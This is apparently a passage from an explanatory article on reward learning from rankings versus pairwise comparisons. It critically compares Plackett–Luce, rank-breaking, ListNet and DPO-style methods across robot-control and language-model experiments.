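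A ranking method had the highest average on each of the other two tasks, 54% against 39% for Door Close and 45% against 38% for Button Press. But six of the eight methods used rankings, which gave rankings more chances of a lucky result. If all eight methods were equally good, with independent errors of the size in these results, we would expect the best ranking method to beat the better of the other two by about 12 points on Door Close and 7 on Button Press. The actual leads were 15 and 7 points.

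Longer rankings may also have been harder for the judge. On Button Press, both formulas did worse with five images than with four. The judge was told to give a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle, while the judge in RL-VLM-F could say it was unsure. Katkuri and colleagues don't report how often the rankings were right, so judging errors are only one possible explanation.

### What the robot experiment leaves open

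The judge was not a person and could rank five images in one call without tiring, so the number of calls is a reasonable measure of its workload. A person would take longer to rank five images than to compare two. Per round, the learner with rankings of five showed the judge 20 images and the learner with pairs showed it eight, so a human judge could have compared more pairs than the pairwise learner requested for the same effort as ranking the 20 images.

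The judge also saw only still images. The two images in a question could come from different attempts or from different moments of the same attempt. Still images make learning easier, because the learner doesn't have to infer which steps of a long recording led to the judgement. They also remove much of the difficulty of ranking, since nobody has to remember six videos. Some behaviour, such as moving too fast, hardly shows in a still image.

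The choice of tasks also limits the results. Katkuri and colleagues needed several trials and camera positions to find tasks the judge could handle, and they made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test.

### Fewer questions, or better ones

Katkuri and colleagues also asked the judge for a single ranking of three images per round on Drawer Open. This took 182 calls, compared with 728 for ordinary pairwise questions and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. The average success rate was 49% with Plackett–Luce and 55% with rank-breaking.

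Success rates in individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. The five Plackett–Luce runs scored 0%, 65%, 15%, 85% and 80%. Katkuri and colleagues point out that Plackett–Luce matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds with an eighth of the calls. But RL-VLM-F scored 100% on the other three.

This test can't show whether a ranking is a better use of a call than a comparison. At the exchange rate for equally good items, 182 rankings of three are worth about 425 comparisons, but the pairwise learner received 728. A fairer test would have given it either 182 comparisons, to match the number of calls, or about 425, to match the information.

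In the same setting, a better choice of images made a larger difference. Katkuri and colleagues reran three of the seeds with images that showed different stages of the task, keeping the number of questions and the ranking size the same, and the average success rate rose from 27% to 93%. Those three seeds had done worse than the other two with random images, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain. Early in training, most random images probably show a closed drawer, and a ranking of three closed drawers contains almost no information about the task.

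Better images might have helped pairwise comparisons just as much, but Katkuri and colleagues did not test this. The result fits the argument for small, well-chosen questions, which is that the content of a question can matter more than the number of items in it.

Collecting more rankings per round may also help. With varied images on Door Close, going from one ranking per round to five raised the average success rate over three seeds from 25% to 62%, although one of those seeds stayed at 10%.

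### Choosing from a fixed list

Lee and colleagues tested policies in a simpler setting than robot control, where the policy picks one item from a fixed list. In their artificial data, the true reward was a weighted sum of five features, and the learner could ask for rankings of up to K of 100 items. The gap between the best available reward and the reward of the policy's choice shrank as K rose from 2 to 10, whichever formula the learner used.

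They compared their own algorithm, which chooses items by uncertainty, with simpler ways of choosing. The table gives the shortfall after 200 questions.

| What the learner asks about | Plackett–Luce | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Five items, chosen by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Five items, chosen at random | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two items, the current favourite and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |

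These figures suggest that the choice of questions helps explain why rank-breaking did better in Lee and colleagues' experiments. With two items the formulas are identical, so the difference of 0.01 in the bottom row must have another cause, such as chance. The difference is no larger with five random items, and it grows to 0.02 only when the learner also uses the formula to choose its questions. Lee and colleagues also attribute the result to the choice of questions, because they approximated the Plackett–Luce version's average over rankings with only five samples. The figures are rounded, so this evidence is not conclusive.

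The extra averaging also takes time. For K = 10, a run of 200 questions took 6.9 seconds with Plackett–Luce and 1.3 seconds with rank-breaking. For K = 2, both took about a second.

They then used real questions with written answers from two collections, TREC-DL (100 answers per question) and NECTAR (seven). A reward model supplied the rankings and also served as the true reward. After 20,000 rounds of ranking three selected answers, the shortfall was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on NECTAR. With three random answers it was 0.29 and 0.21, and with pairs of the current favourite and a random answer it was 0.33 and 0.21. The gain on NECTAR came from choosing the three answers well, since ranking three random answers was no better than comparing two, even though a ranking of three contains more information.

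When the algorithm could select all seven NECTAR answers for ranking, it selected about 4.8 on average. It adds an answer only if that doesn't lower the set's average uncertainty, and with just seven to choose from, it soon runs out of uncertain ones.

These experiments support longer rankings when effort is measured by the number of questions, regardless of how many items each contains. They are also an easier test than robot training, because a policy that picks from a fixed list can't reach states that no one has judged. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot reached such a state when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

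### Rankings of written responses

With language models, a written response takes the place of a trajectory. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses and split them into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, and each response occurs in eight of them. If the pairs are scattered through the training data, the network trains on the same response eight times in one pass and overfits. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch.

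This also saves computation, because the network scores each response only once. Nine responses take nine evaluations of a large network, instead of the 72 needed to score all 36 pairs separately. A listwise fit needs the same nine scores, so the amount of computation is no reason to prefer either formula. Starling, a later language model, used a reward model fitted directly to each ranking with a K-wise likelihood. Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem that favours that approach, but they still see their results as explaining why InstructGPT's method worked.

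The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both approaches and notes that rankings contain more information but take annotators more effort. Pairwise comparisons remain common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and found no improvement from training for more than one pass through the data. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, the researchers trained 120 Bradley–Terry models.

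Most direct comparisons of pairwise and listwise training favour listwise training, but few isolate the effect of the loss formula. *RewardAnything* (2025), which trains a reward model to follow written principles, reports that converting listwise training data to pairs lowered the model's accuracy at judging responses to 73%. However, a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

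Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, trained language-model policies to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reward models learned from sets of five explanations of graded quality. The binary model in the table uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a limited number of pairs. RankNet uses all the pairs in each set, so it is a form of rank-breaking. ListNet is listwise. It converts the five scores into probabilities of coming first, as in the first factor of Plackett–Luce, and matches them to the graded qualities.

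| Reward training | Correlation with true order | PPO steps needed | Quality of explanations | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.55 | 3,200 | 3.2 out of 5 | 18% |
| RankNet | 0.68 | 1,800 | – | – |
| ListNet | 0.92 | 1,000 | 4.1 out of 5 | 9% |

ListNet outperforms RankNet by much more than the small loss of information from rank-breaking would explain. A more likely reason is that ListNet also learns from the size of the quality differences, which RankNet doesn't use. If so, the advantage comes from giving the learner scores, which people don't provide when they only rank responses.

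Bailleux and colleagues attribute the faster policy training to ListNet's wider spread of rewards. The other methods gave good and bad explanations similar rewards, so PPO had little signal to distinguish them. But the scale of a reward is arbitrary, and multiplying the rewards by a constant would widen a narrow range. It would not correct the order of the explanations, which was also worse with the binary model and RankNet than with ListNet.

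The rankings were unusually clean. People wrote only the best explanation in each set, while templates produced the other four in an order fixed in advance, and several larger models learned to rank the sets perfectly. Bailleux and colleagues found that pairwise losses were more robust to noisy human annotations, so the result might differ with rankings from people.

### Training the language model on rankings directly

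Many developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model being trained supplies the reward itself. The reward for a response $y$ to a given prompt is

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under a fixed earlier version, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives ordinary DPO, and putting it into Plackett–Luce gives a listwise version. Here the choice of formula acts on the policy directly.

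*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends the idea to best-of-K choices, partial rankings and Mallows models. Its method outperformed competing ones on three language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Tang and Feng credit both the richer data and the right choice of model, so the result doesn't show what a listwise formula adds when the answers stay the same.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained models with each method on the same rankings, which a reward model produced by scoring five language models' answers to each prompt. They then measured how well the trained models ordered responses and how good the models' own responses were. Two versions of their new method, f-RPO, consistently beat both the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and Tang and Feng's Mallows version on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

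The loss in one of the two winning versions passes each response's reward through the logistic function and multiplies the result by a weight that depends only on the response's place, so it barely resembles a model of how people rank. For a ranking of five, the weights are about 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, so training raises the rewards of the top three responses and lowers those of the bottom two. The gradient for each response's reward doesn't depend on the other four rewards, whereas Plackett–Luce gives larger gradients when the current rewards predict the wrong order.

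So the formula can matter even when the answers are the same, but the better formula need not be a likelihood for rankings. Haldar and colleagues prove that their method preserves the true order of the responses if the rankings contain no mistakes. They kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, which removes the close calls that people find hardest. Their results are of little use for judging how the method handles rankings in which people were careless about the lower places.

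Rankings may also have an advantage when people's preferences differ. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which improved ranking accuracy by an average of 15.2% over a single Plackett–Luce model and a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Because the average covers both comparisons, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using whole rankings and how much from allowing for several groups.
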